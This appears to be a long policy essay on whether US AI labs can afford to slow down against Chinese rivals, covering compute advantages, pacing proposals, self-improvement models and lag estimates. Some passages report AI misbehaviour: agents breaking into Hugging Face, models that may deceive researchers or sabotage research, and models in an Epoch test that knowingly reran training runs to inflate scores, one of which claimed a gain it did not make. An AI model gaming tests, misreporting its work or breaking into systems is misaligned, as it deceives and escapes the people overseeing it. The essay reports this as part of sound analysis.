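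In the example where the United States has 900 units of compute and China has 100, a Chinese project that pooled 50 units could do as much research as an American lab that used 50, or almost 6 percent of the American total. If three American labs each used that much, the United States would still have 15 times as much compute as China left for other uses. Pooling would also take chips away from the factories and services that Chan says Chinese policymakers care about most. So the objection only slightly weakens the American advantage in AI workers. It weakens the advantage in research speed more, and an American lab would need that speed to win back lost months.

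American export controls might also fail, giving China many more chips. The White House already loosened them in December 2025 by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. According to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, the H200 has about 32 percent more processing power than Huawei's 910C, the best Chinese chip in its comparison. Chinese factories are also expanding. Chan cites a report that they aim to raise advanced chip production from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers a year within one to two years. But they still lack the most advanced lithography machines, which only one company, in the Netherlands, makes. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that China's leading chipmaker will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028.

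The world's stock of AI compute is growing so fast that a change in who gets the new chips would quickly alter the balance between the United States and China. At the rate Bogaart and colleagues report, the chips installed in the coming year would provide about one and a half times as much compute as all those installed before. Suppose the ratio of American to Chinese compute is nine to one today, and China's share of new chips doubles from 10 to 20 percent, with the rest going to the United States. The ratio would fall to about seven to one after three months and about five to one after a year. That is still a large advantage, so loosening export controls would not make a short stop too risky. The controls would matter much more to a policy of pacing that lasted for years.

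The remaining objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. Outsiders measure lags imprecisely, and a company that thinks it is six months ahead might be only three months ahead. The AI Futures Project partly answers this in *How to pace the US frontier*, arguing that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would slow too, because they would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. That would stop being true if China caught up and had to rely on its own research.

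Parrack's calculation of nine times as many American AI workers applies when the two countries' models are equally good. If the Chinese models were better, the extra American workers could make up for some of the difference. On a task that a model rarely solves, nine independent attempts are about nine times as likely as one to produce at least one success. That equals about 400 points on CAISI's scale, nearly as much as the eight-month gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In practice the advantage would be smaller, because copies of the same model often fail in the same way and someone has to pick out the right answer. Even so, a Chinese lead of a few months would probably not outweigh the American advantage in numbers on most kinds of work, though a lead that kept growing eventually would.

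### When less compute is enough

A follower could also overcome a disadvantage in compute by getting more out of each chip. According to Chan, Chinese labs do this by building models that activate only some of their parts for each piece of text, and by storing the numbers inside each model less precisely, which makes the model cheaper to run. Dotterrer estimates that efficiency across the whole field improves about threefold a year. At that rate, a Chinese lab would need methods about 14 months ahead of its American rival's to cancel a 3.5-fold advantage in compute. Staying that far ahead would be hard for a lab that publishes its methods, as many Chinese labs do, because American labs can adopt them too.

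A partial shutdown is a more immediate problem for the compute argument. Parrack's figure of 1.9 assumes that both labs have equally capable AI, but a lab that stops using its newest model in research has to use an older one or none. Suppose AI doubles both labs' research speed, and the American lab then stops using it. The Chinese lab still works at double speed, which almost exactly cancels the American advantage in compute. If the rest of the American lab's research continues, the two labs then progress at about the same rate, and the American lab keeps its lead.

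In a fast takeoff, the Chinese lab's AI would keep improving during the shutdown. Once that AI made research four times as fast, the American lab would be working at only about half the Chinese lab's speed. To keep up without AI, the American lab would need sixteen times the Chinese lab's compute, a larger advantage than the United States as a whole has over China.

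## The case that a lead is there to be spent on safety

Many people who want AI development to slow down value a lead over rivals because the leader can use those months to make its AI safer before anyone else catches up. Aschenbrenner, who fears losing even a few months to China, also wrote that "every month of lead will matter for safety too", since countries in a tight race would skip precautions. On this view, the leader should slow down at some point to use its lead for safety, but not for so long that it loses the lead. The disagreement is about when to slow down and for how many months.

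Employees of AI companies publicly backed the idea in July 2026, when more than 1,000 of them signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The AI Futures Project reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for pacing automated AI development. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who signed the letter, said he and most of the signers he knew wanted a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *The Pacing of the Frontier*). Ball expected AI development to accelerate sharply and wanted to limit the acceleration.

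### An extra year or two

Amodei took up the letter's phrase two months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of models, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents that behaved just as badly could take over computers across the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

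He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spend that time on alignment, the work of making AI reliably pursue the aims people intend.

His plan to gain that time has three steps. First, Anthropic would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as its employees have, so they could check whether it kept its promises. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the speed of progress. Governments would help, because some agreements between competitors raise legal problems. Finally, democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

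A slowdown uses up different leads depending on who takes part. If Anthropic slows down alone, it uses up its lead over OpenAI and Google. If all the American companies slow down equally, they keep their leads over each other and use up only their lead over China. If China slows down equally too, nobody's lead shrinks.

An equal slowdown suits whoever is ahead when it starts. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company ahead was Anthropic, which was about to go public. Karpf welcomes Amodei's warning about commercial racing but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk, whose companies would also have had to slow down, both responded favourably to the proposal.

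In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) again rejected a pause as neither feasible nor desirable. Amodei argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are too great to give up and that developers can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed this could be done safely. But he wants a federal law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside the companies, and limit how fast AI can improve AI.

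The limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. This amounts to a short partial shutdown of every major new model, whether or not it looks unsafe. The company could still study the new model and continue its research with the previous one.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's argument that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Amodei supports three bills in Congress to hold China back, including the AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, so he hopes to lengthen the American lead while using some of it for safety. Anthropic had already linked the lead to safety in its scenarios for 2028, where it argued that a lead of 12 to 24 months would also help efforts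 to discuss safety with Chinese experts.

### Fourteen days

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to improve later models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Amodei called this an experiment and may lengthen the wait. Amodei argued that even a short wait prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor.

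*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 days to the pressure to keep up with competitors and satisfy investors. One would expect a company acting alone to face that pressure. OpenAI and Google don't have to copy Anthropic's experiment, whereas a law would require them to wait as well.

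Anthropic also delayed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It said it would wait longer if its safety and security work was not far enough along. No incident prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

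Postponing one training run delays progress less than six weeks without research would, however, because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods until January and then train a better model than they could have in November. The AI Futures Project expects the 14-day wait to delay dangerous AI more than postponing the training run will, provided Anthropic keeps to the wait throughout takeoff.

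The company used the time for alignment and security work. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to these and related areas, and by the end of November it was moving more than 100 others, including some of the senior people who build its models. It found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. If some of those fixes make its models harder to steal, they also protect its lead, which may partly make up for the time they took.

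Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after it announced the pause. One morning's trading is weak evidence about a race that may last years, but it counts against the idea that investors punish any leader that slows down.

### Many years

The AI Futures Project answered Amodei the next day, December 1, 2026. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the waiting period but thinks it should be longer. The group's main objection is that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. It does not believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence, even if AI does much of the research.

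The group therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible. The pause would gain some time and show China that the Americans were serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes such a deal as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The deal holds back the search for better AI methods and requires researchers to publish their ideas, while computing power continues to grow. The group also takes seriously a stricter alternative, Plan S, which would try to gain more than 25 years.

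Plan B applies if negotiations fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race regardless. The United States would resume AI development as slowly as it could without losing, and would look for ways to slow China down. Amodei proposes something close to this from the start, but the AI Futures Project would spend the lead this way only after trying for a deal that made the lead less important.

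By a rough calculation, the leading American lab could delay dangerous AI by about 18 months without falling behind its Chinese rival. Suppose dangerous AI is one year away if the American lab works at full speed. Suppose also that this lab works 1.9 times as fast as its rival, as Parrack estimates, and that the rival would need seven months to catch up if the lab stopped. If the lab slowed to the rival's speed, it would take 1.9 years instead of one, a delay of about 11 months, and its lead would stay the same. It could also stop for seven months, by the end of which the rival would have caught up.

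That is within the year or two Amodei hopes for, but less than a sixth of Plan A's ten-year delay. The calculation also favors Amodei's case, because it assumes that both labs work at a steady speed, and Chinese labs have kept up better since 2023 than Parrack's figure suggests. A group that thinks safety needs a decade has to bring China into an agreement, since no plausible American lead would last that long.

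The dispute depends less on the size of the lead than on how long it takes to make AI safe, and neither side can prove its answer. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that competent work and moderate caution will be enough. The AI Futures Project's estimate of "many years" is also a judgement. The two sides may disagree partly because they would accept different levels of risk. An extra year could greatly reduce a large risk and still leave more than the AI Futures Project would accept.

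### Stopping and starting again

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, supports pacing but opposes a pause. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) he calls it a "blunder" to halt AI progress and resume later from a worse position. He prefers rules that let a government choose the speed of progress. He would use three kinds in sequence: limits on the resources companies put into AI development, safety standards they must pass before going further, and caps on how much progress they may make at a time.

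Leicht explains why he expects a worse position in *Press Play To Continue*, written after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting data centre construction. He thinks the present race has features unusually good for safety. Progress depends on huge data centres that governments can see, and there is little spare computing power for a new method to exploit suddenly. Several private companies share the lead, so no government or single company controls the technology. Democracies control most of the supply chain.

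He argues that if the United States stopped alone, money, chips and talented people would eventually gather in another country, and development would start again there. The new developers would have learned to avoid places where voters might stop them. He accepts that a treaty could prevent this, but expects politicians to pass the easy domestic ban first and leave the treaty for later.

*Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a reply by an advocate of pausing, says the purpose of a pause is to gain time to improve the present situation, and rejects the idea that the race would start afresh. It argues that spare computing power matters little compared with the acceleration that will come when AI replaces human researchers, and that who leads the race matters little if it ends in human extinction. It also predicts that American security officials would strongly oppose a unilateral US pause, and that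 the president would either veto it or try to negotiate an international pause instead.

Leicht conceded in the discussion that he had not developed his point about starting afresh, and then explained it. He doubts that the AI industry's finances would survive a pause, because investors are paying for future growth. Developers would shrink, and some of their chips would go to other uses. Governments and companies that now know advanced AI is possible would look for other ways to build it, perhaps ones designed to escape notice.

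The form of the pause matters. The AI Futures Project suggests that the government could enforce a temporary pause by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. The companies would lose some of the investment that depends on better models, but they would keep their chips, staff and income. A reader of Astral Codex Ten similarly suggested that the United States could keep improving its chips and chip factories while AI research stopped.

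Leicht's objection is therefore strongest against a long national ban on new data centres. It is much weaker against a company that withdraws one suspect model from its research for three months, because three months is too short for an industry to move abroad. The company could still end up in a worse position, but only because competitors had narrowed its lead or overtaken it.

### Early or late

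A leader with only a few months to spend on safety also has to choose when to spend them. Progress is slower early in takeoff, so the leader gives up less by pausing then, but pausing later lets researchers study the systems that are actually dangerous.

Amodei used to think it was too early to slow down AI development. In his view, the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so trying to solve their alignment problems would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He considers today's models an almost endless source of insight into how alignment succeeds and fails.

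*AI pause will likely backfire*, an older essay, makes a similar case against pausing too soon. A pause at that point would have left alignment researchers with no model stronger than GPT-4 to test their ideas on. The essay also warns that a pause could make a later takeoff more sudden, giving researchers less time with each new level of ability.

Waiting to pause carries its own risks, as participants pointed out in *Will someone write about the symbolic importance of the ask for a pause?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. One of them compared pausing immediately with continuing until tests find something dangerous. The second plan works only if the tests detect the danger and people still care enough to act on the result. A late pause also relies on studying models that may be able to deceive researchers. The AI Futures Project makes a related argument that keeping new models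 out of AI research for nine months would postpone the time when a model could sabotage that research or shape its successor to share its goals.

The prospects for a deal may also depend on timing. Another reader of Astral Codex Ten argued that China has more reason to agree to a pause now, while it is behind in chips, than it will have in two years. Anthropic would rather lengthen the American lead first and negotiate from that position. Its plan depends on effective export controls and on preventing the theft of models, because the United States could otherwise lose its lead before using it.

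The two sides are closer on timing than they were in 2023. Amodei wants to begin slowing down now, and the AI Futures Project wants to stop now. The AI Futures Project also sees value in having capable systems to study. Under its ideal regulatory system, outside experts would assess the risk, and companies could advance when they had strong evidence that doing so was safe. This would give them longer to use capable AI for safety research.

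A waiting period partly avoids the choice between using the lead early and using it late, because researchers get some time with each new model before it helps to build the next. But a fixed wait may become too short if takeoff accelerates, because each new model could differ more from the last and take longer to understand. Amodei's proposal allows for this by letting a government agency lengthen the wait substantially, though the pressure to shorten it would probably be greatest then.

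## Whether AI-run research widens a small lead

AI already does part of the research that produces better AI, and the leader has the best AI for that work. Many people infer that a small lead will widen by itself. Whether they are right depends on how they measure the lead, by capability or by calendar time.

### A constant lag and a growing gap

Suppose two developers improve along the same path, except that the follower started six months later and copies nothing. The follower stays six months behind however fast progress becomes, as with Kokotajlo's two cars. The shape of the path determines how the capability gap changes.

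If capability doubles every D months, a leader six months ahead has 2^(6/D) times the follower's capability. Faster doubling makes this ratio larger, but it stays constant as long as the doubling time does.

The ratio grows if each doubling takes less time than the one before. A simple formula with this property is capability = 1/(T − t), where t is the number of months since the start and T is the month in which capability would become infinite. In the last row of the table, T is 18 for the leader and 24 for the follower.

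| How capability grows | Leader ÷ follower at the start | At month 12 | At month 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 24 months | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Doubles every 6 months | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Doubles every month | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 1/(T − t) | 1.33 | 2 | 7 |

Nothing real becomes infinite, so something would have to slow the leader before month 18.

These are illustrations, and the ratio of two models' index scores doesn't measure their relative power. The ratio can depend on where zero falls on the index. Scores of 20 and 10 have a ratio of 2, but adding 100 points to every score would lower it to 1.09 without changing either model.

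A ratio of compute is easier to interpret. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, and 2026, better methods cut the compute needed to train a model to GPT-2's level by a factor of 700. At that average rate, a developer whose methods are six months out of date needs about 1.6 times as much compute for the same result.

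Even when the lag stays constant, the amount of progress a leader gives up by stopping can depend on when it stops. On the accelerating path, three months of work raise the leader's capability by a fifth at the start, but double it between months 12 and 15. A three-month stop in either period shortens the lead by three months, because the follower also speeds up when it reaches the same stage.

### What makes the lag grow or shrink

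The lag itself grows only if the follower takes longer to complete some stage than the leader did. This can happen if the leader has more compute, or if its AI is better at research than the follower's AI will be at the same stage.

The equations in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) make progress proportional to the square root of research compute, as in Parrack's figures, and to how much the current model helps with research. With the same compute, a model at the end of takeoff makes research ten times as fast as a model at the start. Compute doubles every six months, and takeoff at full speed again lasts 18 months.

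The next table adds a follower to these equations. The follower begins takeoff six months after the leader, copies nothing and devotes the same share of its compute to research.

| Follower's compute as a share of the leader's | Lag at the start of takeoff | Lag at the end | Follower's progress through takeoff when the leader finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 6 months | 2.4 months | 52 percent |
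| 50 percent | 6 months | 6 months | 29 percent |
| 29 percent | 6 months | 9.3 months | 20 percent |

A follower with as much compute as the leader makes up more than half of the lag, even though AI is accelerating the leader's research throughout. The follower narrows the gap because it begins each stage later, when everyone has more chips. A follower with half the leader's compute has exactly what the leader had six months earlier, so it follows the same path. The 29 percent in the last row corresponds to Parrack's estimate that a leading American lab has 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart.

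In this model, a takeoff widens a six-month lead only if the leader has more than twice the follower's compute. If compute doubled every nine months instead, the leader would need about 1.6 times as much. American labs probably have a large enough compute advantage over Chinese labs, but may not have one over each other.

A leader could also have AI that is unusually good at research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish this from broader ability, because AI might become much better at optimising AI systems without improving as much at other valuable work. The leader's research would then speed up, but its lead in abilities that matter to armies or customers might grow much less.

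If current methods have a ceiling, the lag eventually shrinks. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models research that becomes harder as AI approaches that ceiling. In its main example, once AI has covered four fifths of the distance to the ceiling, the same effort brings a twenty-fifth of the progress it brought at the start, before counting any help from better AI. The leader reaches this difficult stretch first and slows down, so the follower closes in. A new kind of AI system could raise the ceiling, which would make being ahead valuable again if the leader found it first.

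### The returns parameter

In a software-only intelligence explosion, AI would improve AI software faster and faster without needing more chips. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) distinguishes this from explosions in which AI also designs better chips or builds more of them. Software is the fastest of these to improve because it doesn't require building factories.

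Researchers at Forethought and Epoch AI study whether such an explosion is possible by estimating a returns parameter, usually called r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Software is more efficient when it requires less compute to reach a given level of ability.

The threshold for r is one. Suppose AI does all the research, and software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If r is exactly one, the extra researchers offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and each doubling of efficiency takes as long as the last. If r is above one, each doubling is quicker than the last, and if it is below one, each takes longer and the explosion does not last.

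The threshold follows from a standard equation for research, which Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI:

speed of improvement = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the research effort and A is the software's efficiency. λ measures how much additional researchers help, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The returns parameter r is λ/β. When AI does the research, L grows in proportion to A, so the speed of improvement becomes proportional to A^(1 + λ − β). This rises faster than A if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is greater than one.

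For example, suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes six months. If β is 0.4, r is 1.5, and the next three doublings take 5.2, 4.5 and 4.0 months. If β is 0.8, r is 0.75, and those doublings take 6.9, 7.9 and 9.1 months. Two developers six months apart would stay six months apart in both cases, but the ratio between them would grow when r is 1.5 and shrink towards one when r is 0.75.

Cunningham and colleagues express the threshold in terms companies could measure. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating without extra people or chips if each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate, from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, that the figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a ten-point gain makes research about 2.4 times as productive, rather than the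 four times required.

The 9 percent figure is rough, and they think it has been rising. In a METR note on the paper (2026), two of its authors list many reasons an acceleration could fizzle out. They don't find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and they say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Even below the threshold, better AI can give the leader an advantage. In early 2026, Epoch AI found an eight-point gap between the leader's AI and the best open-weight AI. If each point raises research productivity by 9 percent, research would be about twice as productive with the leader's AI. A follower can reduce this disadvantage by using the leader's public models for its own coding.

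Burtsev reaches a similar threshold with what he calls a reproduction number, analogous to the number of people one infected person infects. A small improvement produces a larger one in the next development cycle if the number is above one, but its effect fades if the number is below one. Adding compute speeds up progress but, in the simplest version of the model, doesn't move the number across the threshold.

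The length of the development cycle limits how quickly a small advantage can grow, because a better model has to exist before it can help build the next one. In Burtsev's equations, an advantage can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each cycle. If that number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, doubling the advantage takes at least ten months. A few months could transform a small lead only if the cycle were much shorter or the feedback much stronger.

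Labs also learn from each other, which can speed up the whole industry without widening anyone's lead. Suppose each improvement at either of two equal labs leads to an average of 0.6 further improvements at that lab and 0.5 at the other. The two labs together then have a reproduction number of 1.1, so their combined progress accelerates, though neither could sustain an acceleration alone. The reproduction number for the gap between them is only 0.6 minus 0.5, or 0.1, so one lab's lead quickly fades.

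### Waiting for experiments

AI researchers can't learn much about a new training method without trying it, and trying it takes chips. If compute limits each lab's experiments, a leader with much better AI gains less from that advantage than one might expect.

A common way to model this is the Cobb-Douglas formula, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. METR (2026) considered it, along with a more general version, to work out how much a researcher gains from faster coding when they also have to think, write and run experiments. If research labour and experiment compute are equally important, AI that makes researchers four times as fast makes research only twice as fast, and a hundredfold speedup for researchers makes research ten times as fast.

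Under this formula, enough labour can still make up for any shortage of compute. The limit is stricter if certain experiments are unavoidable. A project that spends half its time waiting for experiments can't go more than twice as fast, even if its researchers work instantly.

It isn't clear which description is closer to the truth. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. One version of their model suggested that labour could replace compute, but the results suggested otherwise when the model accounted for useful experiments growing along with the largest models.

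Cunningham and colleagues mention that shortages of good training data, compute to run the AI researchers, and people with the judgement to choose what to work on could also slow research. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares current AI to a robot that helps to pick apples but reaches only the low branches. A leader with such a robot gets an early harvest, but a follower gets much the same harvest once its own robot can reach as high, and both still need people to pick the rest of the tree.

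### How well AI does research

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI could invent a training method without help (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to improve on, with 3,000 hours of chip time each and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with SDPO, a recent human-invented method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the SDPO paper.

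GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of SDPO's improvement, apparently by reusing older methods. A more generous estimate, which ignores how much Sol's method slowed training, is 35 percent. Fable 5 claimed an improvement, but its method produced none. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get better scores by chance, although their transcripts show they knew this would inflate the scores. A company using such AI would need people to check its results, which would use up some of the time saved.

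Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably learned about SDPO in training. They still didn't fully match it, so they had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as coming up with one. But the test covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye say models have improved very quickly over the past year.

Kirgis and colleagues found something similar in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results.

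METR's November update also found a large difference between models' engineering and their judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI R&D are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Developers can train AI on coding and mathematics by checking answers automatically, but nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

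AI has done better on open-ended research with a measurable result. IFP cites a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas for an unsolved problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. So even if AI can't yet run a lab, it may already be good enough to speed up much of the lab's work.

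### How much faster companies are moving

The most detailed measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on which Cotra relied. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and conducted about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

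Their main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. METR also found that AI could not yet make very important contributions to the central parts of training without human help.

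Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. This may be because Anthropic's earlier models scored below their actual ability, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

For AI to double the pace of progress, it would have to speed up researchers far more than twofold. Cotra explains that progress comes from better methods and from training compute, and training compute did not speed up. Methods would therefore have to improve two to three times as fast. If experiments matter as much as labour, researchers would have to work about four to nine times as fast. They would also use up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra suggests the figure may now be about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

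These figures surprised some people who follow the subject closely. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* put researchers' speedup at only about 1.55 times. Mowshowitz (2026), who was not surprised himself, reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected overall progress to be 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026.

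IFP notes that Epoch AI's own tests of public data showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see steady progress apart from a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos, but he thinks the company's unreleased models rule out that interpretation. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration, which coincided with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. A new type of model can therefore speed up progress without AI doing much of the research.

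Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to guide or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen steadily. The company attributed the unusually high score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and better organisation.

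The following month, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). Perhaps AI's contribution grew within a few weeks, or perhaps AI had been helping all along without pushing progress above its earlier trend. The interview is weaker evidence than the company's measurements, but it is more recent.

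If Anthropic doubled its speed and Google did not, Anthropic's lead over Google should be growing. But the two companies use different indexes, and Amodei still wrote in November that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The Chinese lag doesn't seem to be growing either. CAISI's estimates of six and eight months for models released in 2026 are close to Epoch AI's average of seven since 2023. The lead could still be wider among unreleased models.

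A real speed-up might also leave the lag unchanged, if the follower's AI brings the follower the same speed-up six months later.

### How soon AI might take over

Forecasts differ on when AI will do research well enough for a takeoff to begin. Cotra points out that if the current acceleration is self-reinforcing, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. IFP cites a simple METR forecast in which AI does more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032.

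The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. But mathematical proofs are much easier to check than research plans, so AI may not improve as quickly at AI research.

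The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published later that month, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

The date also affects how much a lead could grow. Forethought expects a takeoff that begins by the end of 2027 to be fast and driven mostly by software, which makes it more likely that one lab or government gains a decisive strategic advantage. It expects a takeoff in 2035 or 2045 to be slower. On Erdil's median forecast, a leader that lost three months in 2026 would have more than a decade to regain them before full automation, compared with perhaps two years if Patel is right.

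## How fast a follower catches up with a leader that stops

No leading AI developer has stopped long enough for anyone to measure how quickly a follower catches up. Researchers have measured calendar lags instead. Estimating catch-up time from a lag also requires knowing how much of the follower's progress comes from the leader.

### The lag at the end of 2026

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best proprietary model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared them on a progress index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

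Kimi's lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it grew by a day every day after that because Kimi's score didn't change. A follower's lag grows between releases and drops with each new one, so measuring it on a different date can change it by a month or more. The other open-weight models Raschka mentions ranged at launch from 71 days behind, for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, to 175 days, for Ergo. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3, from July 2026, was 95.

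Followers are probably closer than they were two years ago. A chart by yaroslavvb in *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows the open-weight lag peaking at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and falling to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. According to The Decoder, Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag at six to ten months at the start of 2025 and later at four to seven. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes Chinese models' lag falling from 12–14 months to two or three.

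It is less clear that the lag is still shrinking. Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models was three months in late 2025 and four months in early 2026. Epoch AI also found that the Chinese lag has ranged from four to 14 months since 2023. Dborin's *Prediction* examined a popular chart of the shrinking lag and, in its title, forecast a frontier open-source model for December 3, 2026. Raschka found a lag of 93 days on that same date.

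Kimi K3 had already prompted claims that the race was level. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat the best American models in one set of coding tests. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that the model had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month lag. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 noted that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 Sol only seven days before Kimi K3, but doubted that the test scores settled whether Chinese models had caught up.

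Other assessments were less dramatic. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest American models at hacking. A speaker in a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations put that gap at about six months. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that the model was at least four months behind overall, and most likely six. He added that this was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now".

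The same models look much closer to the leader on some tests than on others:

| Model | Lag on Artificial Analysis scores | Lag on government tests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 months (yaroslavvb) | About 8 months (CAISI) |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months (yaroslavvb) | About 6 months (CAISI) |
| Kimi K3 | 3.1 months (Raschka) | About 6 months, hacking only (CFR) |

The longer lag estimates may be more accurate, because CAISI included non-public tests in its evaluation of DeepSeek. Three to eight months is a reasonable range for how far the best Chinese models lag behind released American ones.

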